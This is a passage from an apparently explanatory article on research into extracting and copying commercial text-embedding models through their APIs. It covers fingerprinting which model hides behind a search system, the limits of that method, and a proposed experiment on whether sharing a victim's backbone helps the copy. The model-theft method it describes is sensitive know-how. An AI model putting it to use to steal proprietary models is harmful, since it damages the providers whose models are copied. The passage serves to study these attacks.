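| Answer from the chatbot program OpenWebUI, which also rewrites queries | 44 of 53 |

These totals include the 34 models outside the list, for which the correct answer was "unknown". A method that always answered "unknown" would therefore get 34 of 53 right. With OpenWebUI, the attack identified 16 of the 19 known models and correctly rejected 28 of the 34 others.

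Garra and colleagues conclude that hiding the embedding model behind a search system gives little protection. That conclusion applies to the finished model, not its backbone, and their methods can only match a system to a finished model that the attacker can run or query. Someone copying text-embedding-3-large through OpenAI's API already knows the model's name but lacks the network that OpenAI started from. The methods are more useful to someone who wants to attack a search engine and first needs to know which model to copy.

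Similar search results do not reliably reveal a shared origin either. The method mistook nomic-v1 for its close relative nomic-v1.5, but it also mistook gte-base for bge-base. Both of the latter come from BERT, but so do other models that the method told apart. Comparing vectors directly, as Jha and colleagues did, is a more promising way to investigate a backbone, and the API already gives customers the vectors. *StolenEncoder* (2022), which describes an attack on image encoders, listed uncovering the victim's architecture as future work.

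### The missing experiment

To isolate the effect of the backbone, researchers would have to build the victims themselves. They could take two BERT networks, 1 and 2, with the same design, tokenizer and pretraining text but different random starting weights. They would turn network 1 into victim A and network 2 into victim B, using identical embedding data. Then they would copy each victim from both networks. If S(1, A) is the search score of a copy of A that started from network 1, the benefit of sharing the victim's backbone is

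½ {[S(1, A) − S(2, A)] − [S(1, B) − S(2, B)]}

If the copies of A score 50 with network 1 and 47 with network 2, and the copies of B score 46 and 48, the benefit is ½ × [(50 − 47) − (46 − 48)] = 2.5 points. Each difference compares copies of the same victim, so it doesn't matter if A is easier to copy than B. Subtracting the second difference from the first also removes any general advantage of network 1 over network 2.

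The researchers could add a public embedding model as a third starting model to test whether it saves queries. They would repeat the runs with, say, 4,000, 100,000 and 1 million pairs to see whether any advantage shrinks as the data grows. At 100,000 pairs, testing two victim models with three starting models and five repetitions would take 30 runs. That would cost about $132 in GPU time at the Waterloo rate, plus the cost of building the victim models.

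A separate test on OpenAI's model could check whether the number of dimensions in its vectors matters. Customers can shorten the vectors to 1,024 dimensions, the same number as Cohere's. If a copy trained on the shortened vectors kept a much larger share of their query-only score than the existing copy keeps of the full vectors' score, the number of dimensions would explain at least part of the difference between the two companies.
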